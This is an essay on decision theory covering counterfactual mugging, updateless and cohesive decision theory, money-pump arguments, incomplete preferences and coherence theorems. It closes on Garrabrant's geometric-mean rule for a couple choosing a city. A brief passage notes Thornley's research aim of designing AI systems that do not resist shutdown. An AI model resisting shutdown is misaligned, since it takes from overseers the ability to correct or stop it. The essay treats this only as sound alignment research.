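Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = $4,950. Once you have seen the coin land tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing, so an agent that updates refuses.

Omega doesn't have to be an especially good predictor. If its prediction is right with probability r, paying is worth $5,000r − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − r), so paying is the better policy whenever r is above 50.5%.

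Nesov ruled out the usual reasons to pay. You couldn't have signed a contract in advance, because you didn't know about the game. Omega will never come back, so paying won't help your reputation. He also asked readers to assume that the coin lands tails in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe, which leaves almost no other version of you to collect the $10,000.

A commenter proposed a more familiar version. A company sells a hundred tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. When two tickets are left and nobody has won, the company comes to your house while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys a ticket for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Most people who replied thought they would owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But in Omega's game, the only reason to pay is that the prize depends on whether you would pay after losing. Nothing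 in Bob's story makes the prize depend on that, and you have a different reason to repay him, since you have to go on living next to him.

### Scoring the whole policy

Wei Dai published the theory now called updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input (everything the AI remembers and senses) and must return an output. The output has consequences wherever the algorithm runs on that input and wherever something reliably predicts what it would return. The algorithm's preferences cover a list of possible worlds, written as programs. For each output it could return, it works out how every program would run, then picks the output with the best results overall.

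Dai wrote the mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. With Nesov's sides of the coin, the AI's balance falls to $0 in the tails world if its algorithm pays when Omega asks. In the heads world, Omega predicts how the same algorithm would answer the same request, and adds $10,000 if it predicts that the algorithm would pay. Paying therefore leaves $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as before, and it doesn't change when the AI sees tails, because the calculation still includes the heads world.

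The algorithm can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the right colour. Its best policy is to give red a probability equal to the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as an updating agent would.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version in which the algorithm chooses its answers to all possible inputs together. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, it computes

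EU(f) = the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all the histories E that might occur,

where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It selects the mapping f* with the highest total, and when an input X arrives it returns f*(X). Computing f* requires no input at all, so the algorithm only has to do it once.

In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Meacham reached a very similar rule from a different starting point. He discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece's utility equals its share of the apple, so the whole apple is worth 1, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Taking any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John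 Hawthorne, who devised the case, concluded that being able to bind oneself is useful, and did not count Eve's loss against standard decision theory. Meacham answered that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, and that a rule's success in that problem does not excuse its failure in the original one.

His alternative, cohesive decision theory, scores each complete strategy s by summing ic(w : s) × iu(w) over all possibilities w. Here iu is the agent's initial utility function, and ic(w : s) is its initial probability for w, supposing it follows s. The agent then does whatever the highest-scoring strategy prescribes, which is what it would have bound itself to do if it could.

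Meacham leaves open how to read that supposition. On the evidential reading, we use the probability of w given that the agent follows s, and the agent pays Omega. On the causal reading, we consider what following s would bring about, and whether the agent pays seems to depend on when Omega makes its prediction. Meacham points out that even an agent that can bind itself can't causally influence a prediction made before it was born. The timing makes no difference to Dai's algorithm, because an accurate prediction has to match the algorithm's output whenever Omega makes it.

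### Why defenders call it reflectively stable

According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, agents using the ordinary, updating versions of causal or evidential decision theory refuse Omega's request, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Like the updating agent in the earlier coin-toss example, they have an incentive to rewrite themselves, which is risky. An updateless agent already follows the policy that its prior ranks highest, so no rewritten version could do better by that prior.

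This stability holds almost by definition, however the agent ranks policies. An agent that ranks them by their worst possible result refuses Omega, because losing $100 is worse than gaining nothing, and it would have planned to refuse before the toss. It hasn't updated on anything, and it is just as stable as the agent that pays. So updatelessness alone isn't enough to make an agent pay. The agent must also be willing to accept a loss in one branch for a larger gain in the other.

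### The single-decision argument

Nesov's argument about coherence starts from the fact that an updateless agent chooses its policy once.

1. Coherence is agreement among decisions, so it requires at least two situations in which the agent decides.
2. An updateless agent makes one decision, the choice of a policy. Everything it does afterwards follows from that choice.
3. There is therefore no second decision for the first to agree or disagree with.

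One could reply that each policy produces a lottery, so we can ask which lottery the agent would choose if only some of them were available. Nesov answers that this would mean prohibiting most of the policies after the agent's preferences are settled but just before it decides. To respond, the agent would have to update on the news that only the remaining policies are possible, but it receives no such news in the problem it actually faces.

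The argument has force because a single choice reveals little about a ranking. There are 24 ways to rank four policies without ties. Seeing which policy the agent picks eliminates 18 of them, and the remaining six differ in how they order the other three policies. In the mugging there are only two policies, and an agent that pays shows only that it prefers an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000 to getting nothing. Many rankings that violate independence include that preference. We could tell that Allais's choosers violated the axiom because they made two choices. If they had only chosen 1A over 1B, a utility function could have explained their choice.

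The prior further limits the comparisons an agent has to make. As another participant in the 2022 thread observed, the prior fixes the probability of each possible world, and choosing a policy only determines what happens in each one. In the mugging, both sides of the coin have probability 1/2, so the agent never has to compare a 50% chance of one thing with a 45% chance of another. The independence axiom covers mixtures in every proportion, most of which the agent would never face.

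But an agent can also observe which menu it faces. Meacham's strategies treat menus this way, since they depend partly on which acts are available. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent faces the first Allais pair or the second. One policy covering both pairs takes 1A from the first and 2B from the second. This yields a 50% chance of $1 million, a 22.5% chance of $5 million and a 27.5% chance of nothing. An expected-utility maximiser could at most rank this policy joint best, but an agent that ranks lotteries differently might prefer it to all the others.

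We can therefore observe what an updateless agent would choose from several menus without asking it to update. But this doesn't restore the requirement that Nesov says is missing. The agent's two answers are parts of one policy, which it chose for the overall lottery, and the theory doesn't require them to fit together in any other way.

Nesov concluded that something other than pure updatelessness must be right, and later supported this with an endlessly repeated mugging. Garrabrant agreed with Nesov's description of the single decision but still saw no reason for rational agents to converge on having a utility function, since an updateless theory can take any complete ranking of lotteries as its input. The worst-case ranking above would qualify, although it violates independence because it ranks $5 above $1 but ranks them equally once each is mixed with the same chance of losing $100.

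Garrabrant's conclusion seems right about independence, but the single-decision argument also applies to his own proposal. A complete ranking contains many comparisons, and an agent that chooses once uses only those that put its chosen policy first. If independence needs a justification that this one decision can't provide, so do completeness and transitivity.

### Does paying Omega violate independence?

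The mugging can seem to refute the independence axiom. A participant in the 2022 thread argued, to use Nesov's numbers, that keeping $100 is better than paying it, but an even chance of paying $100 or getting Omega's reward is better than an even chance of keeping $100 or getting Omega's reward. Mixing both options with the same third outcome has apparently reversed the preference, which independence forbids.

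The mistake, as the participant recognised, is that "Omega's reward" differs between the two mixtures. It is $10,000 if the agent would have paid and nothing otherwise. The agent is choosing between an even chance of −$100 or $10,000 and an even chance of $0 or $0. These lotteries have no common part, so independence doesn't apply to the choice between them. To test the axiom, we would have to compare the first lottery with an even chance of $0 or $10,000. Anyone who likes money prefers the latter, but no policy produces it if Omega predicts correctly.

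Once we attach outcomes to whole policies, the violation of independence disappears. An agent that maximises expected dollars satisfies independence by construction, and it pays Omega. It is as reflectively stable as any other agent, so the mugging doesn't support Ihor's suggestion in *On The Independence Axiom* that the most reflectively stable agents "may be precisely those who violate the independence axiom".

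Paying violates separability, which is a premise of Hammond's derivation of independence. Anyone who thinks one should pay Omega therefore has a reason to reject the derivation, but not the independence axiom itself.

Even this reason is weaker than it looks. In the mugging, Omega's prediction makes what the agent gets after heads depend on what it would do after tails. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais gambles, heads pays nothing whatever the agent does, so an updateless agent that maximises expected utility will make the same choice as one that updates. To keep Allais's preferences, an agent must let the heads branch influence its choice even though the choice makes no difference in that branch, and the mugging gives it no reason to do so.

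When a commenter raised this difference, Garrabrant said he hadn't meant that such cases bear directly on Yudkowsky's coin. He meant that the argument about the coin relies on a step that people reject in other contexts, so we should be open to agents that never take that step. This is a reasonable defence of the possibility of such agents, but it isn't evidence that they choose better.

### Indexical uncertainty and the placeholder

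Dai had doubts about independence before he had a theory. *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, which he posted two months earlier, in June 2009, explains why the axiom seems reasonable when we are uncertain about what the world is like. Only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't affect what we want in this one. But an agent can also be uncertain about where or when it is within a world, which philosophers call indexical uncertainty. Then all the places where it might be are real, and what happens in one can matter in another.

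In his example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. You don't know which one you are, but since you will both reason the same way, you should press C.

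To see the conflict with independence, suppose that exactly one vaccine works and that each is equally likely to be the one. Then A and B are equally good, and to you, C looks like an even chance of getting A or B. By independence, an even mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. But pressing A or B leaves a 50% chance that neither of you is protected, while pressing C guarantees that one of you is.

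As in the mugging, we can solve this by describing outcomes for the whole world. "At least one of us is immune" has a utility, and C makes it certain. Dai noticed this but pointed out that the outcome is then the same in both rooms, so the probability of being in one room or the other no longer affects the decision. He concluded that such probabilities would need a new meaning in an extended decision theory. The example therefore shows that independence fails when we treat places within a world as alternative worlds, but not that it fails for lotteries over entire worlds.

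Nesov went further in the comments, arguing that the problem arises for any kind of uncertainty because possible worlds can "trade with each other". Suppose only one of two agents will exist, with equal probability. Whichever exists can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 3 units of what the other would have wanted. Before it is settled which one will exist, the expected amount for each goal is 1/2 a unit if both agents would serve themselves and 1 1/2 units if each would serve the other, even though the two never meet.

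These figures are expected utilities, so the example is an argument against choosing acts one at a time, but not against independence among strategies. In 2009 Nesov proposed choosing whole strategies instead, "so that there is only one global decision", and comparing them by "expected utility (or some other order to that effect)". He later said that having only one decision leaves an updateless theory without coherence. His proposal also left room for an order other than expected utility, as Garrabrant did in 2022.

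Dai wrote up his theory with this discussion in mind. In March 2026 he suggested that the "temporary placeholder" in his original post explains why the theory still uses expected utility, which had puzzled Garrabrant. The placeholder concerns mathematical uncertainty, such as the algorithm's uncertainty about what Omega's prediction procedure will output.

It doesn't explain every use of expected utility in the theory, because the mugging also involves uncertainty about the coin. But in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai averaged over possible worlds only if the agent's preferences about one world are independent of what happens in the others. In the general case, he gave the agent a utility function over the complete list of histories, one for each world. Such an agent could care about how the heads and tails worlds compare, for instance by wanting the worse of the two to be as good as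 possible. So the original theory already allowed most of what Garrabrant wants, though its examples all used ordinary averages.

### Paying for a world that isn't actual

Many people still think you should keep the $100. A commenter on Dai's post about independence explained why: "Because the game is over." Before you knew how the coin landed, you would have wanted to be someone who pays. But now you do know, and nothing you do will get you the $10,000.

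Philosophers make the same point about other problems with predictors. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a theory closely related to Dai's, discusses a case with two transparent boxes. One always contains $1,000, and the other contains a million dollars if a predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. Since you can see what is in the boxes, taking both guarantees you $1,000 more than taking one. People who take only one usually leave much richer, but on this view the predictor is rewarding them for being irrational.

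Meacham considers the objection that a reasonable agent acts on what it believes now. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs. He also denies that his theory ignores evidence, because a strategy can prescribe different acts depending on what the agent has learned. He thinks we should judge a decision rule by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct. That standard supports his theory in Eve's case, where her series of choices looks like a mistake to almost everyone, but much less in Omega's, where many people find it obvious that one should refuse to pay. Meacham admits that his theory has counterintuitive results too. Under his theory, an alcoholic should go to the bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to drink once there.

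A symmetric version of the mugging makes a better case for paying. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who always refuses ends up with nothing. The payer is therefore richer in the actual world, not just in one that never happened. A defender of updating can correctly reply that, given what you would have done had the coin landed the other way, refusing now saves you $100. But anyone who reasons that way however the coin lands ends up with nothing, so their policy is dominated by always paying.

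The appeal to reflective stability is less decisive. Another commenter on Dai's post suggested keeping the $100 and then modifying oneself to pay in future, if such encounters seem likely enough. An agent that updates and can rewrite itself has a reason to pay on future coin tosses, but that reason doesn't extend to a coin that has already landed. Nesov replied that whatever algorithm you can adopt after seeing the coin, you could have adopted beforehand as a conditional instruction. But an agent that has only just begun to think about its policies can't go back and adopt one. For such an agent, the argument from stability supports becoming updateless from now on.

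An updateless agent also needs a prior. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use whatever probabilities the agent happened to start with, and prefers those it ought to have if it had no evidence. The choice can change whether the agent should pay. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Some defenders of paying replied that once you have met Omega, No-mega is no longer a serious possibility. But that reply requires updating on that meeting. An updateless agent must instead hold that No-mega was improbable from the start, and it needs similar judgements about every other predictor that might reward or punish its policy.

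Some defences of paying depend on what other possible worlds are. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) summarises Dai's idea as "You're all your copies at once", and assumes that the heads and tails universes have equal weight. If both universes exist, paying helps someone real. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* thinks updatelessness about ordinary facts fits well with views on which other possible worlds are as real as ours. Paying is harder to justify if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the twentieth digit of pi is even, because that digit is the same in every possible world. An agent can also care about unrealised possibilities without believing that they exist, but then its concern is one of its values, and an agent with other values has no reason to share it.

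*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* avoids the metaphysics by treating the reason to pay as something like cooperation with one's past self, separate from decision theory. This would let someone pay Omega and keep an updating theory for ordinary choices, including the choice after the coin toss in the Allais gambles. But Nesov's agent had never heard of the game before Omega asked for the money, so its past self made no commitment. The agent would have to honour a commitment it would have made if it had known about the game.

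## Cyclic and incomplete preferences when whole plans are chosen

The usual argument for independence doesn't apply to an agent that never updates, because it relies on a coin toss whose result rules out some possibilities. The usual arguments for transitivity and completeness involve no coin toss, so the agent has nothing to update on. But they rely on a series of offers that leads the agent to a loss, and an agent that fixes its answers to the whole series in advance might avoid that loss too. If so, an agent that chooses whole plans may be free to reject transitivity and completeness as well as independence.

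### A cycle with no best plan

*Money-Pump Arguments* begins with an academic in 1955 who cares about both rank and pay. Call an assistant professorship at $6,000 A, an associate professorship at $5,500 B and a full professorship at $5,000 C. The academic prefers B to A and C to B, since each promotion cuts pay by only $500, but prefers A to C, since $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. Suppose they hold A, and the dean offers to swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A, at one cent a swap. If the academic treats each offer as the last they will get, they accept all three and end up with the original job and three cents less.

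An academic who chooses whole plans has four to choose from:

| Plan | Result | What the academic would rather do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every swap | A | Stop after the first swap |
| Stop after the first swap | B less 1¢ | Stop after the second swap |
| Stop after the second swap | C less 2¢ | Refuse every swap |
| Make all three swaps | A less 3¢ | Refuse every swap |

The last plan is dominated, because it leads to the same job as refusing every swap but leaves the academic three cents poorer. But their preferences over the other three plans form a cycle, just as their preferences over the jobs do, so telling them to follow the plan they rank highest doesn't help.

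Garrabrant's way out of the Allais pump is to stick to the plan ranked highest before the toss. That isn't possible here because the academic has no highest-ranked plan. Refusing to update also changes nothing, since nobody has observed anything.

One could add a separate rule for choosing. Under a rule that Gustafsson considers, an option is unacceptable only if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. The full loop beats only C less two cents, and refusing every swap beats both of those, so the full loop is unacceptable. The other three plans are acceptable, and the academic can pick any of them without wasting money. But the choice then rests on the added rule and conflicts with their preferences, because whichever plan they pick, they would rather have picked another.

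An agent can lack a best plan without having faulty preferences. For example, each offer in an endless series might add a dollar to what you hold, but if you never stop accepting, you must give everything back and pay a penalty. However late you plan to stop, stopping one offer later would be better. Gustafsson discusses a series of this kind because it seems to expose people with perfectly sensible preferences to money pumps. The complaint about cycles must therefore apply only to finite menus, where there is always a better plan only if the agent's preferences contain a cycle. If you start from any plan and keep moving to one the agent prefers, then without a cycle you never return to a plan you have left, so you eventually reach one that nothing beats.

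This reason to avoid cycles doesn't depend on updating, but it doesn't rule out every cycle. If the dean also offered a job that the academic preferred to A, B and C, the academic would take it, and the cycle among those three would never matter. An agent that makes a single choice needs only one unbeaten plan in the menu it faces. To rule out cycles everywhere, we have to suppose that the agent might face any menu, and Nesov complained that an updateless theory gives us no reason to suppose this.

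### Paying at the first step

The dean's three swaps would not fool an academic who thinks ahead. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question from a reader of Gustafsson's book, asks why the agent wouldn't look at the whole series first, and Gustafsson accepts the point in the book. An academic who reasons backwards sees that they would take the third swap if they reached it, so taking the second would leave them with A less three cents. They prefer B less one cent to both that and A, so they take the first swap and stop, having paid one cent for a job they like better.

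Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that the charge comes first. Accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay a cent to keep A.
2. Swap A for C.
3. Swap A for B.

The academic prefers B to A, so they would accept the third offer. The second offer is therefore, in effect, a choice between C and B, and they would take C. That makes the first a choice between A less a cent and C, so they pay the cent. They could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson adds more rounds to raise the total payment above a million dollars.

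This also removes an awkward assumption. In another of Gustafsson's pumps, the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, and the argument works only if the agent would trust itself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Here, the predicted choice ends the series immediately, so Gustafsson doesn't need that assumption.

All this strengthens the argument against an agent that predicts its own later choices, but not against one that chooses whole plans. That agent rejects A less a cent, because it can get A by refusing every offer. It must still choose among A, B and C, and its preferences among them are cyclic, as before.

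Suppose the academic settles on A anyway. At the third offer they must refuse B, although they prefer B to A. In the Allais case, the agent could answer Gustafsson's dilemma about resolute choice by saying that its preferences had been about whole plans throughout. The dilemma is harder to escape here, because refusing the first two offers and accepting the third is also a whole plan, and the academic prefers it to keeping A. Settling on A therefore goes against their preferences about plans from the start.

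### From no cycles to transitivity

Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. One of Gustafsson's examples is a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker is therefore indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three. These preferences violate transitivity, but they don't stop the drinker from choosing. If all three cups are available, the drinker can choose two lumps or three, because they prefer no other cup to either.

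Gustafsson has two ways of turning such preferences into a cycle. The first uses small payments, on the assumption that any payment, however small, breaks a tie. The drinker prefers three lumps with a one-cent charge to one free lump, because they can taste the difference and it is worth more than a cent to them. They prefer one free lump to two lumps with a tiny charge. And they prefer two lumps with the tiny charge to three lumps with the one-cent charge, as long as the tiny charge is small enough. So whichever of the three options they choose, they prefer another one on the menu.

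The second way uses gambles over three possible events:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Gamble 3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in the third event, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 in the second, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 in the first. In each comparison, the two gambles are equally good in the other two events. An agent that prefers one gamble to another whenever it is never worse and sometimes better therefore has another cycle of preferences.

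An agent that chooses whole plans might accept the second argument, since it compares complete gambles in advance. But the principle behind the argument is harmless only when the prizes are certain. If the prizes can be lotteries and the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, the principle implies that it prefers an even chance of X or Z to an even chance of Y or Z, which is what independence requires. Gustafsson acknowledges that the principle may seem to assume part of what he later argues for. Someone who rejects independence can still accept the principle for prizes that are certain, such as cups of coffee, while rejecting it for lotteries.

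The first argument requires that small payments always break ties, and they don't always seem to. You might have no preference between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still have none if the trip to Boston cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this attitude has the same problem as being unable to compare the two trips, which he argues against with a separate money pump. So whether an agent without cyclic preferences must satisfy transitivity in full depends largely on whether its preferences must be complete.

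### Gaps in a ranking

Suppose you can't say whether you would rather have an apple or an orange. If you are indifferent, adding ten cents to the apple should make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you have a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

Let A+ be an apple with ten cents, A the apple alone, and B an orange. You prefer A+ to A but can't rank B against either. You start with A+, and someone offers you B for it. You have no preference against the swap, so you might accept. They then offer you A for B, and you might accept again, which would leave you with the apple but without the ten cents.

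Nothing forced you to make either swap. You could have kept the orange, and whoever made the offers would then have given up an orange for an apple and ten cents, which they may not have wanted. Gustafsson therefore doesn't regard these two swaps as a proper pump, but he does use them to argue that your first swap was a mistake:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because you could have kept the ten cents.
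2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the preferences behind it aren't, at least one of the choices must be irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational by itself. You don't prefer B to A, and A+ is no longer available.
4. So the first swap is irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what you happen to do later, so it would have been irrational even if you had kept the orange.

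In short, you shouldn't risk a worse result when there is no chance of one you prefer. Gustafsson uses this rule to build a pump that does force a loss. You hold A, and your inability to rank A against B survives a difference of a cent or two. Accepting any of these offers ends the series:

1. Pay 1¢ to keep A.
2. Pay 2¢ to keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B less 1¢.

You might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third therefore risks getting B less a cent instead of B, with no chance of anything you prefer to B, so you would accept the third. The second offer is then a choice between A less two cents and B, and you might go either way. Refusing the first offer therefore risks getting A less two cents instead of A less one cent, with no chance of anything you prefer to A less one cent. So you accept the first offer and pay a cent for an apple you could have kept for nothing.

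### Remembering what one turned down

The third step of Gustafsson's argument assumes separability, meaning that once A+ is gone, the fact that you could have had it makes no difference to the second swap. Thornley proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences should instead never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. If you have given up A+ for B, you then refuse A and keep B. In the four-offer series, if you have refused B, you also refuse B less a cent, so turning down the third offer is no longer risky and you no longer have that reason to pay at the start.

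The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z, and the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. In that case Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw the choice would have taken X.

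Gustafsson objects to a close relative of this policy, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He finds it hard to see why dropping the plan would be irrational if you no longer prefer to follow it. When you are choosing between A and B less a cent, the lost opportunity to have B is a sunk cost. The objection has some force against an agent that accepts separability elsewhere. But he grants that his main complaint about resolute choice, that it makes agents act against their preferences, doesn't apply here. Keeping Allais's preferences means passing up a certain million after the toss, whereas under this policy you never have to give up an option you prefer.

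An agent that chooses whole plans doesn't need the policy. In the four-offer series, its possible results are A, A less one or two cents, B, and B less a cent. It prefers none of these to A or B, so it can plan to end up with either. A gap in preferences leaves more than one acceptable plan, whereas a cycle can leave none.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes the policy as Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent rules out any available plan that it likes less than another, along with any plan that it ranks exactly equal to one it has ruled out. It then follows a remaining plan that it didn't earlier rank below another plan available at the time. An agent that has swapped A+ for B can keep B or take A, and both options survive the first stage. But at the start it preferred keeping A+ to ending up with A, so it keeps B.

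Petersen shows that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result requires that the agent's preferences contain no loop with a strict preference in it, even if the other links are ties, but they don't have to be transitive. It therefore doesn't cover the coffee drinker, but it does cover someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z and can't compare X with Z.

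The result covers naive agents if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. It also covers sophisticated agents, for whom Petersen can drop this restriction, so it applies even to a sequential version of the transparent-box problem. Resolute agents are the easiest case, because they preferred no other available plan to their own when they chose it.

### Complete preferences after the fact

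Avoiding losses would do little to vindicate incomplete preferences if the rule made an agent behave as though its preferences were complete. John Wentworth, who with David Lorell had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences follow dominated strategies, raised this objection in the discussion of Petersen's article. He said the agent somehow picks one of several acceptable plans at the start, and from then on behaves like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. Wentworth thought the rule "frontloads all the trammelling", using Petersen's term for the gradual loss of gaps.

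Petersen answers that we should look at what the agent was willing to do, as well as what it did. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it preferred hay.

He also gives an example where the difference affects behaviour. Suppose an agent can't rank apples against oranges and may choose from A+, A and B. It might take A+ or B, but never A. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A+ and B would do the same. If both agents then choose from A+, B and B+, where B+ is the orange with ten cents, the indifferent agent has to take B+, since B+ is better than B and B is as good as A+. The agent that can't rank the fruits may still take A+. No single complete ranking allows every choice this agent might make from the two menus.

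Petersen does find some trammelling when new options appear that the agent never considered. Suppose it chooses A over B+, expecting no further choices, and is then unexpectedly offered B in exchange for A. It reliably keeps A, even though it can't rank A against B, because it has already turned down B+, which is better than B. He proves that this effect is limited. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not between groups, its choice among the best members of the groups always stays open.

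Wentworth's concern was practical, because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. For that purpose, it matters what a system will spend resources on once it is running, even if it was equally willing to follow another plan at the start. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements to deal with this, but said he had not yet worked out how they combine with his own rule.

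Petersen's answer seems right as an account of preferences, but it depends on comparing menus. An updateless agent faces only one menu, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences, and an observer couldn't tell whether it had.

### What the cited theorems prove

Yudkowsky and others had written about "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. In 2023, Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them establishes this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses from sets of bets, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does link undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump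 arguments aren't theorems in Thornley's sense, because they need debatable premises such as separability.

One commenter thought this set too strict a standard for calling something a "theorem", since every theorem has conditions and a summary in English will always leave some out. He offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap between possible worlds, and never pays more than it receives over a series of swaps that returns it to the world it started in. Then if it would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it would have to be paid to move from the third back to the first, because otherwise the three swaps would form a money pump.

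Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The commenter himself had noted that giving the agent a price for every swap assumes that its preferences are complete. By the end they agreed about what had and hadn't been proved, but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or just left out a condition. Thornley was right to insist on stating that condition, because it is the one in dispute.

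He went too far in suggesting that, without completeness, the arguments for the other axioms fail. Gustafsson does need completeness to argue for transitivity and for the version of independence that expected utility theory requires. But he doesn't need it to argue against cycles, or against preferring X to Y while preferring a mixture containing Y to the same mixture with X in its place. These money pumps still work against an agent with incomplete preferences if it accepts separability.

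### The premises, axiom by axiom

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) examines the argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. The argument needs the premises that violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss and that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way. For the conclusion to be useful, it must also help us predict what these systems will do. Bales rejects all three claims. Unlike Thornley, however, he suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour, though he doesn't defend this in detail.

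On the second premise, he observes that company boards vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences even when no director has them. Alice and Bob may outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob for Z over X. Companies tolerate this, presumably because few people can exploit it or because voting has other advantages.

He also notices a difficulty for any agent that wants to remove its own preference cycle. Suppose it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and builds a successor that prefers X to Z instead. The successor will pay to trade Z for X, which the original agent considers a change for the worse. This complicates the appeal to reflective stability, because any repair of the cycle goes against at least one of the agent's preferences.

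The first premise fails most clearly for continuity. Take someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. Gustafsson shows that such a person would pay some fixed amount, say a cent, to remove any risk of death, however small. He finds this almost as bad as a money pump. But there is no sure loss, since the person gets something for the cent, and Bales thinks that an agent that gives infinite weight to some outcomes might reasonably pay. Updating makes no difference here, because the person makes only one choice and has nothing to observe or remember.

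In the table, an agent that updates also ignores the options it has turned down, as separability requires.

| Axiom | What supports it if the agent updates | What remains if it chooses whole plans from its prior |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A pump that charges at the first step, given that the agent shouldn't risk a worse result with no chance of one it prefers | No pump: the agent can follow any plan that nothing beats |
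| Transitivity | Pumps against cycles; the rest of the axiom also needs completeness and an assumption about ties or dominance | A cycle can leave a finite menu with no unbeaten plan, which matters if the agent might face that menu; the rest of the axiom still needs the extra assumptions |
| Independence | Pumps against Allais's preferences, and Hammond's proof | No pump, only the intuition that a part shared by two lotteries gives no reason to prefer either |
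| Continuity | No sure loss, only a fixed payment to avoid an arbitrarily small risk | The same |

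## The couple choosing a city: preferences that depend on unreached outcomes

An agent that chooses whole plans can violate independence without losing money, but it still needs a reason to do so. The Allais gambles appeal mainly because of the sure million, and someone who pays Omega can still satisfy independence. Garrabrant's reason is fairness. In a 2022 series of posts on what he calls geometric rationality, his main example of an agent that reasonably violates the axiom is a married couple deciding where to live.

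### Boston alone, Atlanta after a chance of California

Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those are the only options, they choose Boston. Then Bob hears about a job in California, which would be much better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice. They think he has an 80% chance of getting an offer next week, and if he gets it, they will go. If he doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta. Bob does so well in the 80% of cases that end in California that they think Alice should get her way in the rest.

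This plan violates independence because the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, yet prefers an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta to an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Boston.

Garrabrant's rule has two steps. The couple first works out each member's expected utility from a plan in the usual way, then takes the geometric mean of the results:

G(L) = √(EU_Alice(L) × EU_Bob(L))

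Taking the square root never changes which plan ranks higher, so comparing the products is enough. In the general version, utilities run from 0 to 1 and members can have different weights. If one member has all the weight, the rule reduces to maximising that member's expected utility, so ordinary expected utility theory is a special case.

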